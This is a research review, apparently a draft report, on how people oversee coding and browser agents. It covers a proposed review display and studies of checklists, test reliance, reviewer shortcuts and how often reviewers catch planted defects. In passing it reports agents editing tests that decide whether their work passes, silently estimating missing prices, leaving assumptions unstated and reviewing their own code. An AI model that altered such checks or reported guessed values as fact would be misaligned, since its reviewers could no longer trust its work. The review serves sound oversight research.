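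| Code context | Files read but not changed, and search results not opened | File views and searches | Relevant files the agent never found |
| Alternative solutions | Edits the agent undid, and the checks that followed | Reversed edits and later test runs | Better solutions it never tried |
| Necessity | Whether the agent saw a failure before its first edit, with the output | Commands before the first edit | Whether anyone wants the change |
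| Splitting | Edits grouped by goal, and files that serve none | Cycles of reproducing, editing and checking | Whether each group works alone |
| Specialised expertise | A suggested colleague from the project's own list | None | Who understands this code |
| Verification evidence | Each check since the last change, with its author, result and any alterations | Test runs and edits to tests | Faults that no check covers |
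| Impact | Uses of each edited function that the agent found, opened and tested | Searches, file views and test runs | Uses outside the project |
| Completeness | Parts of the request with no matching action, and any limit the run hit | The request, the actions and the end of the run | Requirements nobody wrote down |
| Description–code consistency | Each claim in the closing message beside the matching event, or "no matching event" | Closing message, diff and test runs | Subtle errors about what the code does |
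| Provenance | The agent, model and prompt, and the program that produced the final output | Run metadata | Whether the work is correct |
| Independent evidence (auditing) | The project's unaltered tests first, then the agent's own scripts | Authorship and edit history of each check | Results from outside the run, which need a separate rerun |
| Materiality (auditing) | A mark on changes to payments or other areas the team has listed | Names of edited files | How much harm a fault would do |
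| Incentives (auditing) | Edits to any test or setting that decides whether the work passes | Edits to those files | Why the agent made them |
| Uncertain facts (editing) | Figures and outside facts in the work that appear in no source the agent opened | Edits, file views and search results | Whether a sourced fact is true |
| Diagnosis (editing) | A link from each changed line to the step that wrote it | Edit steps | A cause that the agent never wrote down |

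Seventeen items are too many to read beside every diff, and Estes and colleagues want the summary to stay small. The display could always show four: the request, the checks since the last change, claims with no matching event, and parts of the request with no matching action. The reviewer could open the others when needed.

Hidden items still need a visible status, because a blank space could mean either "no altered tests" or "altered tests not checked." The record may also contain passwords or internal web addresses, which the software must remove before posting anything on a pull request. It should mark each removal so that the reviewer does not mistake the gap for missing evidence.

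## Do reviewers' habits still work when the author is an AI agent?

The draft specification is based mostly on studies of people checking other people's work, and the reviewers' habits may work only when the author is human. Reviewers can question their colleagues, know which ones are careful, and have seen the kinds of mistakes they make. An agent may have no reputation to go on, and its code can look polished while failing in an unfamiliar way. If reviewers' habits do depend on a human author, a display that supports those habits could speed up the wrong checks.

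### Questions, reputation and familiar mistakes

Reviewers question agents less. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed review conversations from 300 open-source projects. When people reviewed human-written code, 31% of their opening comments were attempts to understand it, compared with 17% for agent-written code. Yet the conversations about agents' code contained 11.8% more comments on average. In one, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent agreed, then explained that it could not create pull requests, and the reviewer complained that it should not have offered. Reviewers may ask agents fewer questions because they expect poor answers, or because the agents' changes were simpler.

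*An Eye for Trust* (2026) cites earlier research in which reviewers behaved differently depending on who they thought had written the code. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tested whether the same happens when reviewers think an AI wrote it, in *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026). They tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as each reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some segments as the output of a fictional AI tool. Each segment appeared with the label for some participants and without it for others.

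Participants looked at labelled code for longer. The difference was about 15 seconds, or 60%, on a complex 25-line segment, and negligible on very short segments. The length of their eye movements, which Khojah and colleagues used as a proxy for thoroughness, did not change. The files contained planted faults, but the researchers did not score whether anyone found them, so participants may not have found more faults in the extra time. The label also included the prompt that had supposedly generated the code, and participants may have spent some of that time comparing the prompt with the code.

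Fourteen participants said they used the prompt. Some checked the code against it as they would against a requirement, while others read it first to learn what the code was for. Looking for the purpose before reading the code is a familiar habit, and the prompt is a new place to find it. Reviewers can also question a person about the prompt. One engineer noticed that the code did not match the prompt and asked the submitter which one they had intended.

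Reviewers agree less about which mistakes to expect. Twelve of the 32 changed what they looked for in labelled code. Those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and looked for poor style, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. A display could settle some of this disagreement by showing which mistakes a particular agent has made.

Many practitioners worry that clean, conventional-looking AI code lowers a reviewer's guard, according to blog posts and Reddit threads analysed in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026). Others wrote that they had become suspicious of AI code and now read it more closely. These are opinions, and data on behaviour are mixed. In a sample of GitHub projects, the share of merged agent pull requests that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, which matches the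 rate for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of agents' pull requests, the only person who looked was the developer who had started the agent. Agarwal and colleagues also cite a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time.

### How developers oversee agents

Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at one large technology company. They identified four forms of oversight work:

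- *A priori control:* Developers set limits before giving the agent a task, for example by listing things it must never delete.
- *Co-planning:* They draft a plan with the agent, and split the task into parts that they can test separately.
- *Real-time monitoring:* They watch the agent work and step in if necessary.
- *Post hoc review:* They check and correct the finished output.

The developers rarely monitored agents in real time, perhaps because the tasks they assigned were mostly small and finished quickly. They put a lot of effort into planning, partly to reduce later review. When they did review, many found the agents' code hard to follow because they had not written it themselves. Some felt they had to reread everything each time the agent fixed something.

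To cope, the developers used four shortcuts. They assumed the agent's work matched its plan, although an agent can depart from a sensible plan. They also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed code and explanations for anything odd, and trusted the agent in unfamiliar areas. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding nothing that looked wrong. Another gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when the answers agreed.

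Not everyone worked this way. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would rely on their knowledge of the code. Another thought ignoring the code would be safe only if people had carefully reviewed the tests and made sure they captured everything the product's designers wanted. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce too much to read, and ask which ones are worth keeping. They could not answer that from their interviews, because they did not measure how many faults each shortcut let through.

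### What people had checked when they missed a defect

Dissanayake and colleagues did measure this. They first interviewed 12 regular AI users about times they had accepted output without much thought. Some had done so deliberately because little was at stake, or had stopped checking after a run of good results. Others noticed the lapse only when something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that did not exist.

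In the experiment that followed, 36 people with at least basic Python skills each completed six tasks with a coding agent. Two of the six tasks had a silent defect. Participants had to pass the supplied checks before handing in their work, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants found and repaired the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The catch rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks and was highest for the billing function that ignored refunds. In 34 of the 43 misses, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

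Most of these participants had checked something. The table shows how far they got in the 43 tasks where the defect survived.

| What the participant did | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
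| Recognised the defect but did not repair it successfully | 4 |

In two-thirds of the misses, the participant never tested a specific requirement. When targeted tests produced evidence of the defect, participants recognised it in 30 of 35 cases. Participants mainly struggled to think of the right test. One successful participant noticed that the supplied example never checked whether the code ignored capitalisation, tested this, and saw the code fail.

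After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. Their catch rate then rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to make extra checks, but their checks were better targeted and they interpreted the results more accurately. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

Ordinary programming knowledge seemed to help. Beginners caught 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. These results are some evidence that skills learned on human-written code are still useful for overseeing agents. But most participants were intermediate programmers, not expert reviewers, so the low overall catch rate does not show that expert habits fail.

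### Experts checking an AI's judgments

The 12 participants in *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) had more relevant experience, though in teaching rather than programming. They rated 12 educational videos on 10 qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing, then saw an AI judge's scores and reasons and recorded how far they agreed. The researchers had planted errors of at least two points on a five-point scale in some of the scores. Participants knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores.

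The experts rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores, a pooled d′ of about 1.1, so they had some ability to tell errors from correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They had also formed their own opinion before seeing the AI's, an advantage that someone reviewing an agent's code rarely has.

Knowledge of the subject also mattered. One video on cell division placed DNA copying at the wrong stage. All 12 experts initially accepted the explanation, and one admitted to not knowing enough to judge it. The AI flagged the mistake. The experts knew about teaching but not necessarily biology, so they had no reason to be suspicious.

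Dong and colleagues counted a planted error as caught when an expert disagreed with the AI's score, even if the expert's own rating stayed the same. Experts revised 21% of their ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct score. Keeping the original rating was often a sensible response to a bad score, so the low revision rate doesn't mean the experts failed. But a code reviewer's doubts prevent harm only if the reviewer rejects the change or investigates further.

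### Should agents do the reviewing?

Monperrus (2026) goes further in *The End of Code Review*, arguing that independent agents should review most changes, with people kept for high-risk changes, new architectural choices and cases where the reviewing agents are unsure. He argues that people end up approving agents' code without properly checking it, because the code looks right, the tests pass and real scrutiny takes too much effort. Agents also produce code faster than people can read it, so mandatory human review delays work without making it much safer.

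The silent-defect experiment supports part of this, since participants confidently handed in faulty code. But they also caught half of the defects in the second round, so they were not simply approving whatever they were given. Monperrus relies on existing evidence of what agents can do and does not compare people with agents on the same faults. He acknowledges that a model may overlook the kinds of fault it tends to produce, and suggests using several different models. That precaution is not yet routine. In 94% of the 928 conversations that Zhong and colleagues found between an agent author and an agent reviewer, the agent was reviewing its own code.

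They also found that developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions. Developers may have ignored good advice, so these rates don't measure accuracy. If AI agents take over reviewing routine changes, people would still need a display for the remaining changes, which would often be harder to review.

An AI reviewer might not need to be as capable as the agent it checks. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) had six older or smaller models review the work of GPT-5.4, a coding model, in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*. In one of the faulty changes, a setting was supposed to accept only true and false. The agent added a check that looked correct, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to true, so the code still accepted 1.

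The smallest reviewer saw only the changed lines of nine incomplete fixes and accepted all nine. The researchers then summarised the requirements, the changed code and possible omissions, without checking any of it. Given this summary for 122 further changes, GPT-4.1, one of the better reviewers, rejected 69% of the faulty changes but also 62% of the sound ones. The summary made it more likely to reject changes without helping it tell good work from bad. Needs-based displays could have the same problem, although people might respond differently.

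When the reviewers also received the official test results, five of the six improved on both measures, and GPT-4.1 made no errors. Those tests had determined which changes counted as faulty, so the reviewers in effect had the answer. Guo and colleagues call a disputed requirement *groundable* if the reviewer has an independent check that can settle it. Their result shows that weak reviewers can use such a check, but not that they can come up with one. People in the silent-defect experiment had similar difficulty coming up with a check.

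Guo and colleagues next had a model write the tests and kept only those that failed on the original code because the requested behaviour was missing. The full system, which sent unresolved cases to the smallest reviewer, rejected 76% of faulty changes but also 66% of sound ones. Only 30% of the changes that passed a generated test were sound, barely above the 26% in the whole set. Newer models may write better tests, but a display should not present a pass on one newly written test as proof that a change works.

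### Which habits should a display support?

The evidence suggests keeping some reviewer habits and discouraging others. The proposals below are judgments. The case for countering reliance on passing tests is the strongest because it is based on measurements of missed errors.

| Habit | Approach | What the display could do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting with the purpose | Support | Show the prompt beside the change, with the name of the person who wrote it |
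| Splitting work into testable parts | Support | Show the checks on each part, then any check of the parts together |
| Asking the author to explain | Redirect | Link to the relevant step, and offer to run a test as well as ask the agent |
| Relying on the author's reputation | Replace | Show the agent's measured error rate on similar changes, if the team has one |
| Taking passing tests as proof | Counter | List the requirements that no test covers |
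| Judging the plan instead of the work | Counter | Mark where the agent departed from its plan |
| Skimming for oddities | Direct | Put unsupported claims and high-risk changes first |
| Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas | Counter | Suggest a colleague who knows the area |

Studying current practice alone would not have produced this division. Suppose 5% of the changes that pass an agent's tests are faulty. A developer who always trusts the tests will be right 95% of the time and may never hear about many of the faulty changes. In an interview, that developer would say the shortcut works. Asking people how confident they felt would not help much either, since most participants who missed silent defects felt sure of their work. A designer who only counted what developers relied on might put a large green tick for passing tests at the top of the screen.

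The two researchers who analysed the developers' interviews initially disagreed about the shortcuts. One saw them as risky, and the other saw them as ways of coping. They resolved the disagreement by looking at why developers used the shortcuts. Those reasons explain the habits, but a developer can have a good reason for using a shortcut that misses serious faults.

Defenders of cognitive task analysis can reasonably reply that analysts can choose experts by their measured performance and also study what everyone missed. The table of misses, for example, suggests that reviewers need help finding requirements that nobody has tested, a need that general interviews might never have revealed.

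But choosing experts this way takes more data than the experiment collected. Each participant faced only two silent defects, and six people caught both. If everyone had been equally skilled, with a 39% chance of catching each defect, about five would have caught both by luck. With 20 defects each, the typical error in a person's measured catch rate would fall from about 35 percentage points to 11, which is small enough to identify large differences.

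Analysts can learn from smaller samples by comparing the same person's successes and failures. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other. On average, they spent longer on the task where they caught it and felt they had been more thorough. An interviewer could show each of them both recordings and ask what prompted the useful test. The defects differed in difficulty, so several people would need to review the same ones. Analysts would also need to repeat the work as agents change, since a habit that catches one model's omissions may catch few of the next model's mistakes.

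## Have aids built from expert practice caught more errors outside AI?

Researchers tested aids for checking work long before AI agents needed oversight. These include checklists for code reviewers, in use since the 1970s, fraud questionnaires for auditors, and control-room screens redesigned to make faults easier to see. Few of these aids came from a formal study of experts, so how each one was developed matters as well as its results.

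### Checklists for code review

A checklist is the simplest way to pass on what a careful reviewer looks for. Wurzel Gonçalves, Fregnan and colleagues tested two versions with 67 professional Java developers from an outsourcing company in India (*Do explicit review strategies improve code review performance?*, 2022). They asked each developer to review one small code change and two large ones, which contained 22 defects between them.

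One group had no aid, and another had a list of 18 items beside the code. A third had a guided checklist, in which software presented the same items one at a time, highlighted the code each one applied to, and made the reviewer mark it as checked before moving on. The researchers took the items from published Microsoft checklists, not from a study of expert reviewers, and revised them after feedback from six Java developers.

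All three groups caught very few defects.

| Review | Defects | No aid | Checklist | Guided checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change | 3 | 7.4% | 13.6% | 20.0% |
| Large change A | 9 | 8.6% | 7.4% | 5.9% |
| Large change B | 10 | 1.2% | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| All three | 22 | 7.0% | 9.7% | 7.3% |

The most favorable results come from only a few catches. On the small change, the guided checklist's 20% was nine catches by 15 people, compared with six by 27 people who had no aid. On large change B, the ordinary checklist's 4% was eight catches by 20 people, compared with three by 25. Wurzel Gonçalves told Horizons, a Swiss research magazine, that the guided version does not help with complex changes because "it limits the individual approach". That may be right, but these numbers are too small to confirm it. People with the guided checklist spent an average of 82 minutes on the three reviews,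 compared with 51 for those without an aid.

The checklists had an advantage because the researchers had made sure that at least one item related to each defect, which a team writing a checklist for future changes could not do. But most participants did not regularly review code, and 39 had already worked for more than eight hours that day, so the trial provides little evidence about experienced reviewers. The researchers also measured only how many defects participants found and how quickly, so false alarms would not have counted against a checklist.

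### Giving each reviewer a job to do

*An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading* (Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich, 1999) describes four weaknesses of checklists. The items usually come from past defects, so reviewers may overlook new kinds of defects. Checklists often contain too many questions and little explanation of how to answer them. Reviewers do not have to record how they reached their answers, and every reviewer has to check everything.

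Perspective-based reading is meant to fix some of this. Each reviewer reads the code as a tester or someone else who will depend on it. The reviewer has to produce something while reading, such as test cases, a diagram of which functions call which, or a description of what a function does, and then answer questions about it. For the invoice fix, a reviewer reading as a tester would write down a British date and an American one and work out what the new code does with each. With a checklist, the reviewer might only have to judge whether the tests are adequate.

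Laitenberger and colleagues compared perspective-based reading with a checklist in three rounds, with 60 professional developers at Bosch Telecom. Pairs who used perspective-based reading found more defects than pairs who used the checklist, and spent less effort per defect.

This is some of the better evidence for an aid, but the study was a quasi-experiment, so who used which technique, and when, was not fully random. The researchers also counted the different defects that each pair found between them. Two people with different jobs may find fewer of the same defects, which would raise the pair's total even if neither became a better reviewer. A lone reviewer of an agent's work would not get that benefit.

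Other trials of such techniques have had mixed results. When 59 students inspected software designs, those using perspective-based reading caught 69% of the defects and those using a checklist caught 70%. Laitenberger and colleagues also describe an experiment in which students who followed detailed instructions based on a system's inputs, outputs and files found fewer defects than students who had no instructions. The experimenters thought differences in experience had distorted the result. In two experiments on another technique, students did no better than usual, possibly because they had too many new things to learn at once.

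The perspectives come from the roles of people who use the software, not from watching expert reviewers. The technique resembles expert practice mainly in that reviewers investigate the code instead of just reading it.

### The order of the code

Some aids change how the code appears without changing the reviewer's instructions. In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli tested an aid more closely connected to reviewers' own practice. Baum had earlier used observations and surveys to work out principles for ordering the parts of a change, such as keeping related parts close together and showing reviewers information before they need it.

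The trial had 50 participants, 46 of them professional developers. Each reviewed two large changes, one in a better order and one in a worse order, according to the theory. They found a median of 10.1 defects per hour with the better order and 7.0 with the worse one, but the results varied so much that chance could easily explain the difference. The most promising comparison, which kept each file's parts together and varied the rest of the order, had medians of 8.7 and 5.5. In another comparison, reviewers found slightly more defects per hour on average with the supposedly worse order.

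Baum and colleagues had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants, but they got only 50 and had to divide them among three comparisons. The trial therefore cannot rule out a useful benefit. They told participants to comment whenever they suspected a defect, even if they were unsure. This instruction makes sense in a study of missed defects, but it encourages false alarms, which the main measures did not count.

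The difference between the two trials' reviewers was far larger than any effect of these aids. Wurzel Gonçalves and colleagues reused the three changes from Baum's trial. Baum's participants had caught 59% of the defects in the small change and 35% in each of the large ones. The outsourced developers caught 12.5% in the small change and 7.5% and 2.4% in the large ones. Selection probably explains part of the gap. Baum's participants were mostly volunteers competing for a cash prize, and those who dropped out had tended to do worse on the small change.

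### Where a file appears

Most review tools list files alphabetically, regardless of importance or risk. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) tested whether a file's position affects what reviewers catch. They asked 106 people, mostly software developers, to review a five-file change. The first and last files each contained a planted error, and the researchers swapped those two files for about half the participants.

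| Planted error | Caught when its file came first | Caught when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| A discount rule that leaves out one membership level | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| A missing instruction that adds an extra charge to British deliveries | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference is clear for the discount rule but could be due to chance for the delivery charge. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, so they may have given the last file less attention. Moving a file adds no information, so this is a rare case in which layout alone seems to have changed the catch rate. The result does not show which file a tool should put first, and whichever file comes last will still be at a disadvantage.

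Evidence from real projects is weaker. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) analysed 330,343 pull requests that changed more than one file. Of the files listed first, 56.7% were later part of a bug fix, compared with 61.5% of those listed 30th. Rates this high suggest that the measure includes many bugs no reviewer could have caught at the time. Alphabetical order also groups files by folder, so later files may differ from earlier ones in ways other than position. Files that received more comments were no less likely to need a bug fix later, which is a reason not to judge a display by how much reviewers write.

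Developers' opinions are not a reliable guide either. In a survey of 1,355 developers for *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026), 63.9% were concerned that alphabetical order might make them miss bugs. But when Fregnan and colleagues asked participants whether position had affected their own performance, more than 70% said no for each error, including the one where position clearly had an effect.

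A tool could also show the tests before the code they check. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes a controlled experiment in which reviewers who saw the tests first found more defects in the tests and the same share of defects in the main code. This order could help when an agent has altered a test, as in the invoice case.

### Splitting large changes

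Reviewers often ask authors to split a large change, and size probably does matter. Baum and colleagues studied one kind of defect in which the code passes two values to a function in the wrong order, so the reviewer has to compare two places to notice it. Participants caught this defect 76% of the time in the small change. They caught a similar defect in one of the two large changes 36% of the time when they saw that change before the other large one.

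di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, tested splitting directly. Their 28 participants were developers and postgraduate students, who reviewed about 100 lines of changes to a computer game. Half received everything in one pull request. The others received the same code in two, one for a new feature and one that tidied existing code. There were three planted errors.

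| Measure | One pull request | Two pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | 20 of 42 (48%) | 17 of 42 (40%) |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 |
| Average review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes |

Only the difference in false alarms (unfounded comments) was statistically significant, and it involves just seven comments. In one, a reviewer complained that a variable was never used, but it controlled how many times a step repeated. Reviewers may make fewer such mistakes when they can see what belongs together. An unfounded comment wastes less time than wrongly rejecting a whole change.

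These results are compatible with the effect of change size that Baum and colleagues found. Their small change gave reviewers much less to read, and everyone reviewed it first, when they were fresh. Di Biase and colleagues split the same amount of code into two parts, so reviewers still had to read all of it. Splitting may help more if different people review the parts.

### Fraud questionnaires

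In 1989, the accounting researcher Karen Pincus published a trial of a fraud questionnaire with 137 auditors from a large firm. The questionnaire listed warning signs of fraud. Some auditors assessed a company that had committed fraud, and others assessed one that had not. In each group, some auditors used the questionnaire and some did not.

Auditors who used the questionnaire considered a wider and more uniform range of warning signs. But they rated the risk of fraud at the fraudulent company lower than auditors who worked without it, while both groups rated the honest company about the same. The questionnaire therefore made it harder to tell the two companies apart. The auditors gave ratings instead of verdicts, so these results cannot provide a catch rate or a false alarm rate.

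Several explanations are possible. A fraudulent company will look normal on most questions, and the many reassuring answers may lead auditors to give too little weight to the few worrying ones. A list of warning signs gives auditors no guidance on how to weigh the signs or interpret them together. Auditors may also stop looking once they have completed the form, even if the strongest warning sign is not on it.

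Stephen Asare and Arnold Wright found a similar problem in 2004, when 69 auditors assessed a case based on a real fraud. Those who used a standard risk checklist gave lower risk ratings than those without one. Auditors who received a standard list of audit procedures also planned less effective checks for fraud than those who designed their own. The trial included no honest companies, so it could not show whether the checklist would also reduce false alarms by lowering their ratings.

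More active help with interpretation may work better. In 1997, Martha Eining, Donald Jones and James Loebbecke compared unaided auditors with others who used a checklist, a statistical model or an interactive expert system. Auditors who used the expert system were better at distinguishing levels of fraud risk. Similarly, Simon found that auditors identify more relevant risks when they connect warning signs with managers' goals. Both results suggest that connecting warning signs helps auditors more than a longer list of them.

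### Control rooms and intensive care

Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen introduced ecological interface design in the late 1980s for systems such as power plants. Designers use cognitive work analysis to identify the constraints on a system, then show them on the screen. In a water tank, for example, the difference between inflow and outflow should match the change in the water level. A conventional display might show three separate numbers, while an ecological display could draw them so that a leak appears as a mismatch, even if nobody had thought to program an alarm for leaks.

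Vicente and his colleagues tested this with a simulated system of pumps, valves, heaters and two water tanks. In the longest trial, six people practised for about six months. Three used a display of the physical equipment, while the other three used an "ecological" display that also showed the flows and balances governing it. The second group detected faults faster and diagnosed them more accurately. Six people is a very small sample, but shorter trials with the same simulation also favoured the ecological display for diagnosis.

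The ecological display had more information and a different layout, so the trial does not show how much each contributed. That may not matter much to designers of oversight displays, who also choose what to show. Accuracy does matter, though. Dal Vernon Reising and Penelope Sanderson found in 2004 that having fewer sensors could make people worse at diagnosing failures with an ecological display. If software calculates a balance when readings are missing or faulty, the display may mislead people about where the fault is.

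Catherine Burns and colleagues later tested ecological displays with licensed operators in a nuclear plant simulator. The displays helped operators understand the plant's state in situations its designers had not anticipated, but had no clear advantage in familiar ones. The study measured awareness, not faults caught. Still, it supports the argument that constraints, such as the billing function's zero balance after a full refund, apply even to faults no expert has seen.

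A trial in intensive care comes closer to the needs-based approach. Intensive-care records can contain a huge amount of data about each patient, most of it irrelevant to any one decision. In 2011, Adil Ahmed, Brian Pickering and colleagues compared the hospital's standard electronic record with a display whose content came from studying which data clinicians use. The 20 clinicians used both to answer questions about patients.

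Clinicians worked faster, made fewer errors and reported a lower workload with the new display, which was based on what practitioners use. In a later hospital trial by Pickering's team, clinicians also spent less time gathering data before their rounds. But the errors were the clinicians' own mistakes in understanding a patient's condition, not faults they missed in someone else's work. The display made relevant facts easier to find, which would not necessarily help a reviewer notice that a plausible piece of code is wrong.

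### Training people to work like experts

Training can use the same knowledge as a display, but it changes the reviewer's skills, not what the screen shows. Evidence that training works does not show that a display with the same content would work.

James Staszewski's work on landmine detection is perhaps the clearest success for aids modelled on experts. Many modern mines contain very little metal, and soldiers with standard training often missed them. Staszewski studied highly skilled operators of handheld detectors. They moved the detector to find the edges of the area where it responded, built a mental picture of the area's shape, and compared it with the patterns that different mines produce.

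Soldiers found many more low-metal mines in tests after taking courses that taught this technique. The technique also gives soldiers a way to tell mines from scrap metal, so the gain probably didn't come only from treating more signals as mines. Soldiers learned it by practising on buried targets and finding out whether they were right, and a label on the detector reading "check the shape of the signal" would probably have helped very little.

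Militello reports a similar success in medicine. Her team used cognitive task analysis to develop training to help doctors at a children's hospital recognise sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They drew the cues and the scenarios for the simulations from interviews about real cases. She writes that the training improved both recognition of sepsis and patients' outcomes.

Teachers have also turned fact-checkers' habits into lessons. In 2022, Sam Wineburg and colleagues published a study of 499 American high-school students, some of whom took six lessons in lateral reading. These students improved more at evaluating websites than those who had their usual classes. The researchers scored how well students evaluated sources rather than the share of errors they caught, but the result shows that people can learn the method fairly quickly.

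Telling people to check other sources is not enough. Kevin Aslett and colleagues reported in 2024 that people who searched online to evaluate false news articles became more likely to believe them. One explanation is that their searches often turned up other unreliable pages, which a skilled fact-checker would have skipped.

### Which aids worked, and why?

The table groups the main aids by what they appear to have achieved. Some of the results come from a single trial.

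| Aid | Origin of its content | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective-based reading | Roles of people who use the software | More defects found by pairs at Bosch, but not by students inspecting designs |
| Moving a file to the top | Chosen by the experimenters | More catches for one of two planted errors |
| Ecological display | Constraints on the system | Faster detection and better diagnosis of faults |
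| Mine-detection course | Study of expert operators | More mines found |
| Sepsis training | Cognitive task analysis | Better recognition of sepsis |
| Intensive-care display | Study of the data clinicians use | Fewer mistakes and less time |
| Splitting a change | Reviewers' requests | Fewer false alarms, with no gain in catches |
| Better order of code | Observations and surveys of reviewers | No reliable difference |
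| Code review checklist | Published lists | No reliable difference |
| Fraud questionnaire | Lists of known warning signs | Lower risk ratings for a fraudulent company |

Studying experts does not seem to be enough to make an aid work. The principles for ordering code came from observing and surveying reviewers, but it is uncertain whether the principles help. Studying experts is also not always necessary, since ecological displays are based on how the system works. The two courses modelled on experts had good results, but both also included practice, which a display does not provide.

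A better explanation is that the successful aids gave people new evidence about the case they were checking, or a way to obtain it. A tester's worked example can reveal a wrong result, a balance can expose a leak, and tracing a signal's edges can distinguish a mine from scrap. Most of the checklists and questionnaires only listed things to consider, so people still had to work out whether each one was a problem. The silent-defect experiment with coding agents is consistent with this explanation, because its participants mainly struggled to think of the right test.

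This explanation does not cover every result. Moving a file to the top gave reviewers no new evidence, and seems to have worked by getting them to look at it for longer. The trials also differed in participants, tasks and comparison conditions, so the pattern could have other causes. For example, the people who diagnosed faults with ecological displays had practised with them, whereas most of the developers who received a checklist were new to code review.

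For the invoice fix, the pattern suggests showing the original test's failure rather than a reminder to check for altered tests. The reminder would be easier to build, but it would be much more like the checklists that made little difference.

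## Do displays built around reviewers' needs catch more agent errors?

Most trials of displays for AI agents measure how quickly people work, how well they understand the agent or how much they like the screen. Two trials from 2026 also measured how people handled an agent's wrong answers. With the new displays, people in both trials found the right verdict or answer faster and felt more confident, but they handled at most a few more wrong answers correctly. Neither research team used cognitive task analysis to choose what to show, so the trials test needs-based displays only in the looser sense.

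### What people missed in a full record

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Its standard display, called a trace, shows the agent's plan, each action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves while thinking aloud, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. The three set tasks were to put a Hawaiian pizza in an online basket, list a recipe site's tuna appetisers, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Participants could correct the agent or try again, but 16 of the 31 completed attempts still ended in a wrong result.

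The aquarium task went wrong in 10 of 12 attempts. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, although residents pay different prices. Two participants spotted this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching.

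Participants complained that the trace was long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer, or opened the details only when something seemed unlikely. This saves time, but an estimated ticket price can look as plausible as a real one. Some noticed a problem and carried on anyway. One said, "I'm just gonna trust it," after seeing that the agent was not using the official website.

These figures are not a catch rate, because each run went differently and participants sometimes changed their minds about what they wanted. One participant received five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was probably good enough. Aquarium prices varied by day, and three participants wanted to use the average, the highest or the weekend price.

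The researchers watched and interviewed users, and concluded that a better display should be shorter, make good use of screenshots and point out choices that the user had left open. They did not look for people who were especially good at finding agents' errors, or reconstruct hard cases with them, as an analyst using the critical decision method would.

### Flowchart, citations or requirements

For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand, each linked to annotated screenshots:

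- *Flowchart:* The agent's main actions, in the order it took them.
- *Citations:* A short written justification of the answer, with links from its key phrases to the screenshots.
- *Requirements and assumptions:* A checklist of what must be true for the answer to be right, followed by the agent's assumptions. If the user wants the price of a Friday train ticket, one requirement is that the agent searched for Friday trains. For museum passes, one assumption is that the family will bring no guests.

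Participants judged each finished answer right or wrong, or said they had too little information. With each display, they saw two wrong answers and one right one. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers misjudged | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 1 of 12 | 7.1 minutes |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 2 of 12 | 4.9 minutes |
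| Requirements and assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 0 of 12 | 9.0 minutes |

People made the most catches with the requirements display, six more than with the flowchart. But each display had its own tasks, and the two wrong answers in the requirements display may have been easier to catch. The researchers also counted "insufficient information" as a catch for four of the six wrong answers, including both of those with citations. People spent the most time with the requirements display and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations, so some of the extra catches may have come from the full trace.

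Participants' reasons are more informative than the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they most often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Another task asked for the worst-rated series starring Ted Danson on Amazon's streaming service. The agent answered *Mr. Mayor*, but the right answer was *CSI: Cyber*. A sensible plan is to list his series, compare their ratings and check which ones Amazon has. A flowchart of those steps would look fine even if the agent had misread a rating.

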